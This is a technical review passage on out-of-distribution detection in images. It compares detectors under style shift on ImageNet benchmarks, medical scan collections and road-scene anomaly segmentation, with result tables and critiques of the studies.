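Five of the eight detectors are below chance on the shifted images, so they usually give a familiar object in a new style a higher score than a new object in a familiar style. The nearest-neighbour distance makes this mistake in about two pairs out of three. Of the scores in the table, it transfers most directly to novelty detection because it doesn't need class labels, although the network that supplied its features was trained with them.

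The standard ranking predicts the full-spectrum ranking poorly. ASH, which discards most of a network's internal activations before scoring, ranks first of these eight in the standard test but fifth in the full-spectrum test. MOS rises from sixth to first. Zhang and colleagues got a higher full-spectrum score, 69.7%, by combining SHE with a network trained on randomly altered images.

Guglielmo and Masana's results are among the most recent full-spectrum scores. Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), sorts the activations in a network's next-to-last layer by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank across ID training images. It then computes the energy score as usual. RAS has no settings to tune, whereas most competing methods need example outliers for tuning.

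They average AUROC over five OOD datasets, two near and three far, which gives higher figures than averaging over the near-OOD datasets alone. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, full-spectrum | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 76.3% | 67.2% |
| GradNorm | 75.2% | 63.2% |
| SHE | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| ReAct | 73.6% | 60.9% |
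| RAS | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| ViM | 69.1% | 64.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 66.3% | 62.8% |

ASH has the best average on both, but its results on ImageNet-1K range from 54.7% for SSB-hard to 89.5% for a collection of textures. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, it wrongly flags an average of 57% of ID images. Where the two papers report the same detector, the scores agree to within rounding, so they are probably the same runs, which Guglielmo and Masana took from the public leaderboard, rather than an independent replication.

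Counting the shifted images as ID lowered RAS's score by 16 points on ImageNet-1K, from 86.6% to 70.3%, and by 26 points on ImageNet-200, from 89.5% to 63.6%. The fall is larger on ImageNet-200 mainly because shifted images make up about four fifths of its ID images, compared with just over half on ImageNet-1K. All 30,000 ImageNet-R images belong to the 200 classes of the smaller benchmark. Solving for the score on shifted images alone gives similar results, about 56% on ImageNet-1K and 57% on ImageNet-200. Full-spectrum scores are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks that mix ordinary and shifted images in different proportions.

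### Are detectors more sensitive to style than to content?

A fall in the full-spectrum test shows that style affects the scores, but the OOD datasets usually differ from ImageNet in style as well as content. A detector could therefore do well in the standard test partly by recognising that a picture came from another collection. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this difference by taking 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that both sets of images came from the same collection process.

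To find classes that were really new, the researchers removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the hierarchy of concepts. For example, "frozen dessert" contains pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in ways that are missing from the hierarchy. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and six more reviewing the images. Some pairs of classes, such as violins and violas, look almost identical.

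Newer detectors lost almost all of their advantage over softmax confidence when style was nearly constant. On OpenImage-O, an OOD dataset from another source, a version of ASH had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for softmax confidence. On ImageNet-OOD, where style is nearly constant, the same version of ASH had 79.5% and softmax confidence had 79.8%. The best of the nine detectors beat softmax confidence there by less than one point. All figures are averages over 13 convolutional networks.

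When the ID images were all ImageNet-R renderings, all nine detectors scored below 50% against ImageNet-OOD. Softmax confidence scored 48.0%, ASH 46.2%, energy 38.9%, nearest-neighbour distance 36.9% and ViM 35.9%. These figures are close to those for shifted images in the near-OOD table above, although the networks and OOD images differ. With sketches as the ID images, nearest-neighbour distance fell to 26.3%. Corrupted photographs lowered scores less, and softmax confidence reached 55.5%.

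Sketches may be easier to detect simply because they are further from photographs than one kind of photographed object is from another. To test this, the researchers measured how far each image lay from its closest ImageNet-1K neighbour, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and measured how well detectors separated each group from ordinary ImageNet images. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, detected the renderings in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, by a statistically significant margin. The comparison depends on one network's measure of distance, but it makes unequal distance a less likely explanation for the whole effect.

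The researchers also tested ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned what is familiar, so a detector based on it should perform at chance on any dataset. Detectors were near chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag heavily blurred images as OOD and to score noisy images and ImageNet-R's renderings as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Some sensitivity to style therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula rather than from training.

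Small changes can matter too. A trained ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors ranked it as more familiar than at least 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, but one of the detectors, ViM, ranked the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images. This single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

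### When ID and OOD images both change style

The full-spectrum protocol applies the style change only to familiar content, which makes style a misleading cue. Lee and colleagues pointed out that in deployment, a change in the weather affects both known and unknown objects. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) also object that the protocol doesn't control the style of the OOD images, which makes it hard to separate the effects of style and content.

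The first benchmark, ImageNet-X, takes both its ID and OOD images from ImageNet-1K. It groups closely related classes by their parent class, then makes half of each group ID and half OOD. For example, a Dalmatian is ID and a Great Pyrenees is OOD. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C and adds the resulting images to the ID and OOD sets, so about half the images in each set are shifted.

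All nine detectors in the study use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Five are "zero-shot", which means they compare an image with written class names and need no further training. The other four are "few-shot", which means they also learn from a few example images of the known classes.

| Detector | Type | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | few-shot | 81.0% | 75.1% | 5.8 |
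| CLIPN-A | zero-shot | 77.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 |
| EOE | zero-shot | 77.1% | 71.8% | 5.3 |
| CoOp | few-shot | 76.6% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| GL-MCM | zero-shot | 75.4% | 70.8% | 4.6 |
| MCM | zero-shot | 74.3% | 68.8% | 5.5 |
| LoCoOp | few-shot | 73.7% | 68.4% | 5.3 |
| NegLabel | zero-shot | 72.2% | 68.5% | 3.7 |
| IDPrompt | few-shot | 67.4% | 62.3% | 5.1 |

Every detector lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points, and the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, most detectors lost more than 10 points and the ranking changed considerably. Different networks and OOD images may explain part of this difference, but the protocol alone would tend to produce it. About a quarter of the pairs in the two-sided test combine a shifted OOD image with an ordinary ID image, and even a detector that relies on style can easily separate these.

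Noda and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that few-shot training makes detectors slightly more dependent on the training style. Few-shot detectors fell by an average of 5.9 points and zero-shot detectors by 5.3, and the largest fall was for CLIPN-A, a zero-shot detector.

Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses naturally occurring style changes. It contains wildlife photographs from camera traps in new locations and satellite images from new years. AUROC ranged from 57.6% to 78.7% on the wildlife images and from 51.4% to 56.4% on the satellite images. NegPrompt, which was best on ImageNet-FS-X, was worst on the wildlife images.

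CLIP seems to have trouble recognising these species in any style, so the low scores should not be attributed mainly to style. Zero-shot classification was more accurate at the new camera locations (14.7%) than at the old ones (7.6%), and the study gives no AUROC for the same classes without the shift. Making a detector ignore style would help little in such cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP with their full-spectrum protocol. It detected far-OOD images substantially better than a network trained on ImageNet labels, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. They also added a simple classifier to DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, and it did better than the label-trained network in every comparison. Large-scale pretraining therefore seems to help, but the CLIP detectors' drop in performance on ImageNet-FS-X shows that style still affects them.

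### When the style change is the target

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) treats the shifted images themselves as what a detector should find. A gradual change in medical or sensor data can signal that a model's predictions are becoming unreliable, and differences in style can reveal AI-generated images.

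One study divides shifts from ImageNet into near shifts (ImageNet-V2's new photographs and AI-generated pictures of ImageNet objects) and far shifts (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C). It evaluated 14 OOD detectors, five anomaly detectors and three diffusion-based methods, and concluded that methods given no shifted examples fail on near shifts. It names two of the anomaly detectors, PatchCore (which compares image patches) and SimpleNet, as ineffective at detecting shifts that affect the whole image.

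This result and the finding that detectors are more sensitive to style than to content mostly concern shifts of different sizes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used renderings, sketches and corruptions, which are far shifts in this classification. A detector trained with shifted images was better on near shifts, with an average AUROC of 89.8%, but most of the methods that used no shifted examples beat it on far shifts. A simple nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 54.4% on near shifts and 74.8% on far ones.

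ImageNet photographs are also very diverse, so a new photograph from ImageNet-V2 probably falls within the variation that the detector has already seen. Photographs of factory parts all taken under one lamp vary much less, so the result doesn't show that small changes in lighting are harmless for industrial detectors.

ASH's results show how the protocols can favour opposite properties. ASH has the highest average in Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum results, but Gabetni and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct were among the weakest at detecting shifts. They suggest that scores based on class outputs discard the subtle cues needed for this task. Losing those cues hurts a detector meant to flag a new camera but helps one meant to ignore it. ReAct doesn't always fit this pattern, however. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used ImageNet-R as the ID side, it had the lowest AUROC of the nine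 detectors, 35.0%, so it was certainly responding to style in their networks.

Gabetni and colleagues' own method, S-PUNA, uses known normal images and an unlabelled pool of normal and shifted images. It labels the pool images closest to and furthest from the normal set, extends these labels to neighbouring images and trains a classifier on the result. When half of the pool was shifted, its AUROC was 97.9% on near shifts and 98.5% on far ones. With only 5% shifted, the average fell to 91.6%. The method needs a sample of the shifted data in advance, so its results aren't comparable with those of a detector trained only on normal images.

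### Should a detector flag a familiar object in a new style?

Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that a detector should not flag an image of a known class as unknown just because its style is new. Zhang and colleagues agree and give two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something unknown. Second, if a system classifies only the images its detector doesn't flag, flagging new styles prevents the classifier from using whatever ability it has to generalise to them.

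The opposing view, known as failure detection, is that a detector should reject any input the downstream model would get wrong. An image is then ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD otherwise. New classes are always OOD because the classifier has no correct label for them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute this view to several other groups and test it alongside the usual aim of detecting new classes, without endorsing either.

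Suppose the fruit detector works alongside a classifier that labels the fruit. Both sides would accept a sketched banana that the classifier labels a banana, and both would flag a laptop. They disagree about whether to flag fruit that the classifier mislabels, such as a sketched banana or a photographed apple labeled a pear. Style shift makes this disagreement more important because it causes many more mislabelings.

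Zhang and colleagues' benchmark provides an estimate of how often the two approaches disagree. Their standard classifier was right on 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet images and 54.4% of the full-spectrum set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. The full-spectrum test rewards a detector for accepting the other 65%, which the classifier mislabels, while failure detection would count those acceptances as errors. Across all ID images, ordinary and shifted, the two approaches give opposite answers for 46%.

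This weakens the argument about generalisation, at least for this classifier, because rejecting the shifted images would lose about one correct answer for every two mistakes prevented. That could be worthwhile in a medical system. For a classifier that handles new styles well, the same policy would mostly discard correct answers.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored the same detectors on the same images under both definitions. The table shows AUROC with ImageNet-R as the familiar content and ImageNet-OOD as the new content.

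| Detector | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| ASH | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| Largest logit | 40.4% | 68.9% |
| Energy | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 36.9% | 52.7% |
| ViM | 35.9% | 67.1% |

Softmax confidence goes from slightly worse than chance to fairly good when the benchmark tests whether it detects the classifier's mistakes, even though its scores stay the same. It improves because the classifier got many of the renderings it ranked as unfamiliar wrong, so those rankings no longer count as errors. The nearest-neighbour distance improves much less and stays close to chance. Its response to style is therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier will make a mistake, and can't be justified as failure detection.

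Softmax confidence beat the newer detectors in all of the study's failure-detection tests. An experiment with ordinary ImageNet images helps explain why. Using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence improved the detection of new classes by 0.7 points but made failure detection 2.8 points worse. The new classes had nearly the same ranks under both scores, and the difference came from misclassified ImageNet images, which the largest logit ranked as more familiar. That helps when the detector should accept every known object, but it makes classification mistakes harder to catch.

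A detector can score high on failure detection and still be weak at detecting new classes. In a test with 50,000 ImageNet images, a classifier that was right on 76% of them, and ImageNet-OOD as the new content, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 86.9% for failure detection but only 79.8% for detecting new classes. In the same test, a detector that separated new classes from known ones perfectly but couldn't tell the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers would have a failure-detection AUROC of about 86%.

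A detector could also be perfect at failure detection but score only 77% in Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test. It would do so if it gave every correct answer a low score and gave mistakes and new objects the same high score. No detector can be perfect in both tests unless the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar content. As classifiers get better at handling new styles, the two definitions of an error differ on fewer inputs.

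The choice also depends on what happens after an input is flagged. Someone looking for new categories, for example to collect training data, does not need blurred images of a known class, such as dogs, but someone trying to avoid wrong predictions needs to know about them if the classifier is likely to fail. Failure-detection labels also change whenever someone retrains the classifier, while full-spectrum labels depend only on the list of known classes.

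But that list doesn't always settle what counts as new content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, but if the network has really learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat could also be a familiar animal with an unusual appearance. They left such cases out of ImageNet-OOD, so its scores don't show how detectors handle them.

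Many novelty detectors are used without a classifier. In factory inspection, for example, the detector's decision may be the final output, so there is no separate prediction that could fail. The developer then has to decide from the task which features are core. In this case, a familiar part should pass even under a new lamp.

A system can also decide separately whether to flag an input and whether to report a change of style. Gabetni and colleagues agree that models should be invariant to covariate shift, but argue that operators still need to know when it occurs. A system could use one score to detect new content and another to monitor style. A sketched banana would then pass the first check, while a sudden run of sketches would trigger the second, prompting the operator to test whether the classifier still works.

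## Medical images and road scenes

Hospitals image the same organs with different stains, scanners, resolutions and preprocessing. Laboratories dye thin slices of tissue before viewing them under a microscope, and the resulting colour depends on both the tissue and the staining protocol. The scanner that digitises the slide changes the colours again. A higher-resolution camera records finer texture. Preprocessing can remove whole structures, such as the skull, which software often deletes from brain scans to leave only brain tissue.

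A detector trained only on healthy images can flag any of these changes as disease. Cancer cells often have enlarged nuclei that take up more dye, so a stronger stain can make healthy tissue look more like cancer. A change of site can also alter an image more than the disease does. Removing the skull from a brain scan, for example, changes the whole rim of the image, whereas a small tumour changes one part of it.

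### Brain scans with and without skulls

Mirzaei and colleagues measured their largest fall in AUROC for any existing detector when they tested RD4AD, Deng and Li's teacher-student detector, on a different collection of brain scans. They had trained it on healthy scans from a collection called Br35H, in which the skull is visible as a curve around the brain. On test scans from Br35H, its AUROC for separating tumours from healthy brains was 98.6%. On the second collection, in which the skulls are absent, its AUROC was 43.7%, which is below chance.

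If RD4AD treated the skull as a sign of a healthy brain, as Mirzaei and colleagues suggest, it would flag every scan without one. That would make the threshold useless, but it doesn't explain the AUROC by itself, because no scan in the second test, healthy or not, has a skull. A possible explanation is that RD4AD scores an image by its largest teacher-student difference. If the missing skull produced a difference of about 0.8 at the rim and a tumour produced one of 0.6, healthy and tumorous scans would both score about 0.8, and small variations at the rim would determine their ranking.

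The two collections may also differ in scanners, patients and types of tumour, so the skull may not cause the whole fall. Removing the skulls from Br35H's own test scans would show how much the skull contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

Mirzaei and colleagues ran ten existing detectors on six pairs of medical collections. They trained each detector on normal images from one collection in each pair and tested it on both. The table gives AUROC before and after the shift for three of the detectors, and the average for all ten.

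| Images | Training collection | Shifted collection | RD4AD | UniAD | Transformaly | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Br35H, with skulls | "BraTS 2020", without skulls | 98.6 → 43.7% | 86.7 → 74.2% | 93.7 → 54.7% | 91.3 → 58.5% |
| Retina | APTOS | DDR, from 147 Chinese hospitals | 92.4 → 58.7% | 92.4 → 59.6% | 89.2 → 63.0% | 90.5 → 59.2% |
| Skin | ISIC 2018 | PAD-UFES-20, from smartphones | 85.1 → 61.9% | 78.9 → 72.5% | 75.4 → 50.1% | 81.0 → 60.3% |
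| White blood cells | Low resolution | High resolution | 61.2 → 53.2% | 55.7 → 60.8% | 79.1 → 57.2% | 66.2 → 56.1% |
| Chest X-rays | RSNA | PD-Chest | 64.8 → 59.7% | 70.3 → 60.1% | 71.2 → 70.3% | 66.8 → 61.0% |
| Lymph node tissue | Hospitals 1–3 | Hospitals 4–5 | 60.0 → 56.3% | 62.1 → 56.7% | 64.0 → 63.8% | 64.8 → 60.4% |

Two of the labels are misleading. Mirzaei and colleagues call the chest pair "Chest CT-Scan", although both collections consist of X-rays. They call the second brain collection BraTS 2020 but cite a different public collection, Brain Tumor.

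After the shift, the average is between 56% and 61% on every pair, whatever it was before, so a small fall doesn't mean that the detectors were robust to it. The tissue detectors lost only 4 points on average, mainly because they were already poor at recognising cancer in images from the hospitals used for training.

Detectors designed to withstand changes of style did no better on brain scans. One of them, GNL, fell from 98.1% on the original scans to 48.7% on the shifted ones. Mirzaei and colleagues also tried seven more recent detectors, known mainly for their results on factory images. These scored between 88% and 92% on the original scans and between 60% and 71% on the shifted ones.

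### How much of the fall comes from the change of site?

A detector can do worse on a second collection because the images look different or because the disease there is harder to see. Mirzaei and colleagues repeated five of the six medical tests with the collections swapped, which helps separate the two explanations. The swapped tests measure how well a detector does on the second collection after training on normal images from that same collection. Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC after training on the other collection, followed by the AUROC after training on the same one.

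| Test collection | UniAD | ReContrast | Transformaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, without skulls | 74.2%, 90.4% | 55.7%, 88.1% | 54.7%, 81.0% |
| Skin, from smartphones | 72.5%, 82.1% | 67.3%, 85.1% | 50.1%, 79.1% |
| White blood cells, high resolution | 60.8%, 69.8% | 50.7%, 75.1% | 57.2%, 72.1% |
| Chest X-rays, PD-Chest | 60.1%, 73.6% | 60.2%, 76.2% | 70.3%, 78.4% |
| Lymph node tissue, hospitals 4–5 | 56.7%, 69.7% | 60.4%, 68.7% | 63.8%, 70.9% |

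Training on the same collection gave a better result in all 15 comparisons, by 7 to 32 points (16 on average). Both figures in a cell come from essentially the same images, so difficult test images can't explain the gap.

On tissue slides, these three detectors lost less than 2 points on average when the test images came from hospitals 4–5 instead of hospitals 1–3. But they scored 9 points lower on hospitals 4–5 than the same detectors trained on tissue from those hospitals. Cancer seems to be easier to detect in the images from hospitals 4–5, which masked most of the effect of the change. The tissue sets are by far the largest, with 77,862 test images from hospitals 4–5, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9-point gap. Results for the high-resolution blood cell collection are much less certain because it has only 100 images.

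These results have some weaknesses. Mirzaei and colleagues ran the tests to support their own detector, and they used the other detectors' default settings, which may not suit medical images. They report the variation between runs only for their own method. They also write in the main text that the training sets contained no images in the shifted style, but in an appendix they mention adding normal shifted images equal to 5% of the training set. If the appendix is right, the detectors failed even after training on a few examples of the new style.

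### Detectors that recognise the scanner

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence from tests of 24 scoring methods on tissue slides, brain scans and videos of surgery. The detectors start from classifiers trained with labels, so the results apply only partly to novelty detection. Gutbrod and colleagues also want a detector to flag a change of scanner, because medical training sets are often too small for a classifier to generalise well. They report changes of scanner and changes of content separately, so their results are still useful to someone who wants a detector to ignore a change of scanner.

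The tissue benchmark uses small crops from tumour slides. The classifier learned to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue, using images of one tumour type from one scanner. Two of the test sets show the same tumour type but come from other scanners. Two others show new tumour types but have the original scanner, institute and staining protocol. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each test set from familiar images.

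| Score | Same tumour type, new scanners | New tumour types, same scanner |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 98.6%, 99.8% | 71.5%, 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, next-to-last layer | 56.9%, 60.3% | 63.7%, 52.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 56.7%, 59.2% | 63.3%, 50.6% |
| ViM | 59.0%, 60.5% | 62.0%, 50.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.7%, 55.0% | 60.2%, 53.7% |

A detector that ignored the scanner and recognised new tumours would score near 50% in the middle column and near 100% in the last. MDSEns does almost the reverse. It sums Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute its sensitivity to scanners to these early layers.

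To catch 95% of the crops from the two new scanners, MDSEns wrongly flags only 3.6% and 0.8% of familiar crops. To catch 95% of the crops with new types of tumour, it wrongly flags 84% and 87% of them. (The paper's text defines this metric the other way round, but its values are all whole multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 familiar test crops.)

An average score can hide this weakness. The benchmark has seven sets with new types of tumour, and in five of them the scanner or staining protocol changed too. MDSEns scored about 99% or more on all five, which raised its average for new tumour types to 91.8%, by far the best of the 24 methods. Its layer weights may have contributed, because the researchers fitted them to examples of OOD images, most of which also differed from the training images in style. A novelty detector has no OOD examples to fit its weights to.

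The other four scores in the table are much less sensitive to the scanner, but they barely detect new types of tumour either. Removing the early layers from MDSEns would therefore not be enough to make it a good detector of new tissue. Its deeper features would also have to distinguish the tumour types, and the network was trained to recognise dividing cells, a task that hardly depends on that distinction.

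*OpenMIBOOD* shows that removing the skull from every brain scan doesn't solve the problem. Gutbrod and colleagues used only images without skulls and realigned the scans from one device to match the rest. They then tested two changes of style, a new scanner and a different MRI setting that alters the contrast between tissues. Nearest-neighbour distance separated these images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 98.8%, slightly higher than its average of 97.7% for images with new content, such as strokes and tumours. A threshold that caught most of the strokes would probably also flag most patients scanned with the new scanner or setting.

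In the surgical videos, nearest-neighbour distance usually gave smoky frames lower OOD scores than clear ones, with an AUROC of 34% for separating the two. The choice of videos may explain this result. All the clear test frames came from one operation outside the classifier's training set, while many of the smoky frames came from operations in it. Those smoky frames may have scored lower because they shared patients and lighting with the training images.

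Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that medical metadata can identify a new device or site but not visual artefacts such as ink marks on the skin. They therefore want the detector to flag these artefacts. Where reliable metadata exist, a hospital could use them to identify changes such as a new scanner, instead of monitoring style with a separate image-based score.

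### From real streets to a video game

Road scenes change in similar ways, because streets differ between cities and the same street looks different at night or in rain. Mirzaei and colleagues trained detectors on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, and tested them on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The average AUROC of the ten existing detectors fell from 82.8% on Cityscapes to 66.0% on the game images. UniAD had the highest AUROC of the ten on Cityscapes, and it fell from 92.0% to 59.7%.

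The game images are also inherently harder. When UniAD trained on normal images from the game, it scored 78.6% on the game's test images, so about 13 points of its 32-point fall come from the harder test and about 19 from training on real streets. By the same comparison, training on real streets lowered ReContrast's score by 16 points and Transformaly's by 19.

The test is only a rough guide to how these detectors would behave in a car. Mirzaei and colleagues cropped each image to its central 256 by 256 pixels. They labelled the crop normal if it contained only roads, buildings, cars, trees and a few similar classes, and OOD if it contained anything else, including a pedestrian, a bicycle or a traffic light. They treated an empty street as safe and a crowded one as unsafe. But pedestrians and traffic lights are familiar parts of city traffic, and a car has to recognise them rather than treat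 them as unknown. A single small traffic sign is also enough to make the whole crop OOD.

A car would also never meet this change of style, from real streets to rendered ones. The game differs from Cityscapes in textures, lighting, street layout and traffic all at once. The result shows that these detectors depend on the appearance of their training images, but we can't tell from it how much performance they would lose in fog or in another country.

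### Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel

Most research on unknown road objects starts with a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. Each pixel also gets an anomaly score, and the scores form a map of where unknown objects may be. In the usual test, the network is trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes, which include pedestrians, and the unknown objects are things outside those classes, such as animals or rocks.

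Unknown objects may cover very little of the image, so a low false-alarm rate can be misleading. In LostAndFound, an early collection of objects on German streets, they cover 0.12% of the pixels. If a detector finds 95% of those pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one flagged pixel in ten belongs to an unknown object. Researchers therefore also report average precision, which summarises precision (the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous) over all thresholds. Random scores get an average precision roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so a result of 40% is further above chance on LostAndFound than on a collection in which unknown objects cover a tenth of the pixels.

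*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single network can recognise familiar things in new conditions and still flag unknown objects. Training for one goal can interfere with the other. Networks trained to flag unknown objects also became uncertain about cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes, while those trained to cope with new conditions tended to be confident about everything, including the unknown objects.

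Gao and colleagues address this by generating training images that contain both kinds of change. They start with the label map of a Cityscapes scene, which shows the class of each pixel, and paste in the outline of an object from another collection. An image generator then draws a complete new picture from the map, guided by a text prompt that can specify the place, time of day and weather. The result might be a snowy street with an unknown animal on the road. Because the generator draws the scene and the object together, they share lighting and the object has no visible pasted edges. Another program removes pictures in which the generator failed to draw the object or drew something from a known class.

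The researchers then train the anomaly score on pairs of pixels. If an unknown pixel has a score of u_o and a known pixel has a score of u_k, the loss for the pair is

max(λ − (u_o − u_k), 0)

The loss is zero once the unknown pixel scores higher than the known pixel by at least the margin λ. If the margin is 2, the unknown pixel scores 3 and the known pixel scores 2.5, the loss is 1.5, so training pushes the scores further apart. The known pixels come from both the original and the generated images. A further term penalises known pixels in a generated image if their scores are too high compared with those in the original. Together, these terms train the network to raise its score much more for an unknown animal than for snow on a familiar car.

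Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the anomaly score and keeps the network's features fixed. The second also adjusts the features, but ignores the pixels with the largest classification errors, since these errors often come from flaws in the generated images.

They tested the method on two datasets that combine unknown objects with new conditions. ACDC-POC contains 200 real photographs taken in bad weather or at night, to which another generator added unknown objects. MUAD is entirely synthetic, and its test set has 240 images. The table shows average precision (AP), where higher is better, and FPR95, which here is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. All methods use the same type of segmentation network.

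| Method | Trained for | ACDC-POC, AP | ACDC-POC, FPR95 | MUAD, AP | MUAD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | neither | 3.9% | 55.5% | 1.3% | 72.8% |
| Altered colours and blur | new conditions | 2.1% | 72.8% | 1.0% | 81.1% |
| RobustNet | new conditions | 4.4% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 58.6% |
| PEBAL | unknown objects | 20.7% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 47.6% |
| RPL | both | 77.8% | 1.2% | 27.7% | 24.5% |
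| Altered colours and outliers | both | 80.7% | 1.3% | 21.0% | 20.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | both | 82.4% | 1.0% | 36.1% | 18.7% |

Training only for new conditions can make detection worse, as it did with altered colours and blur on both collections. RobustNet improved both measures on MUAD but raised the false-alarm rate on ACDC-POC.

Most of the improvement over standard training comes from showing the network artificial outliers, which RPL and PEBAL also do. Compared with RPL, the generated scenes and the new training procedure add about 5 points of average precision on ACDC-POC and 8 on MUAD. The gain was clearer in classifying known objects in bad weather. On ACDC-POC, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class rose from 46.9% with standard training to 54.1%, while RPL and PEBAL scored slightly below standard training.

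Tests of separate parts of the method support combining new objects and new conditions in the same generated image. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs, average precision was 83.7% when the generated data contained only new objects in familiar conditions, 87.6% when some images had new objects and others had new conditions, and 90.2% when the same images had both.

The images alone don't improve every measure, however. Training an existing detector, Mask2Anomaly, on them with its original procedure raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 79.7% to 85.5% but worsened FPR95 from 13.5% to 22.4%. FPR95 fell to 7.5% only with the new training procedure. Without the step that ignores the generator's mistakes, average precision on MUAD dropped from 36.1% to 20.2%.

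The main test doesn't measure the effect of weather directly, because it doesn't show the same objects in clear conditions. The unknown objects in both collections are also artificial. Objects added to real photographs may carry traces of the image generator that make them easier to detect than real rocks or animals.

### Real objects in bad weather and other countries

Test sets of real unknown objects have mostly lacked bad weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared five earlier test sets and found that four contained only clear conditions, while the fifth included some frost and night scenes. The paper introduced ComsAmy, a benchmark of 468 photographs found on the internet. Of these, 250 show clear weather and 218 show conditions such as rain, fog, snow, sandstorms or darkness. The photographs contain 48 kinds of unknown object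 on city streets, country roads, deserts and other terrain.

Xia and colleagues report that leading detectors do substantially worse in these conditions and easily mistake normal parts of the scene for anomalies. Their method also uses an image generator to make unknown objects for training. On average across ComsAmy and older benchmarks, it improved existing detectors' average precision by about 5% and their FPR95 by about 10%.

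The photographs make the test more realistic than one with artificial objects, but they don't isolate the effect of weather. The clear and bad-weather photographs show different objects in different places, and a desert road differs from Cityscapes even on a sunny day. To do that, researchers would have to photograph the same objects on the same road in several conditions.

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) tested three detectors on roads in India after training them on video from German streets, where the traffic and street layout are very different. All three, including the researchers' own, wrongly marked many areas as obstacles, and a night scene produced even more false alarms. The evidence is a few example images without error rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the failure isn't limited to rendered scenes or to one type of detector.

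### The cost of each error

In medicine, a false alarm usually takes up a specialist's time and may lead to further tests, while a missed tumour can delay treatment. A missed case is generally more serious than a false alarm, but false alarms are much more common because most patients screened are healthy. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can make a system unusable.

Mirzaei and colleagues report false-alarm rates for Transformaly, an existing detector. When set to catch 95% of tumours, it flags 10.6% of healthy brain scans in the training style and 48.7% in the shifted style. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people, of whom 10 have a tumour. The detector finds nine or ten of the tumours in either style, but the number of healthy people it flags rises from about 105 to about 482. The chance that a flagged scan shows a tumour falls from 8% to 2%. If a specialist has to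 check half of all scans and almost never finds anything, the detector saves little work, and the specialist may start to ignore it.

Those rates are only a rough illustration, because some figures in the same table can't be right. The paper reports that on factory images in the shifted style, Transformaly catches 95% of defects while flagging 37.9% of normal parts. Any detector that does this has an AUROC of at least 59%, but the paper gives 51.4%. The example also assumes that the clinic has chosen a new threshold for the shifted scans, since the detector might flag nearly everyone with the old one.

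A missed obstacle on the road can cause a fatal crash within seconds. Xia and colleagues therefore count an object as an anomaly in their benchmark only if it is on the road or able to move onto it, and is large or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. Evaluation ignores twigs and roadside billboards, so a detector's score doesn't depend on whether it flags them.

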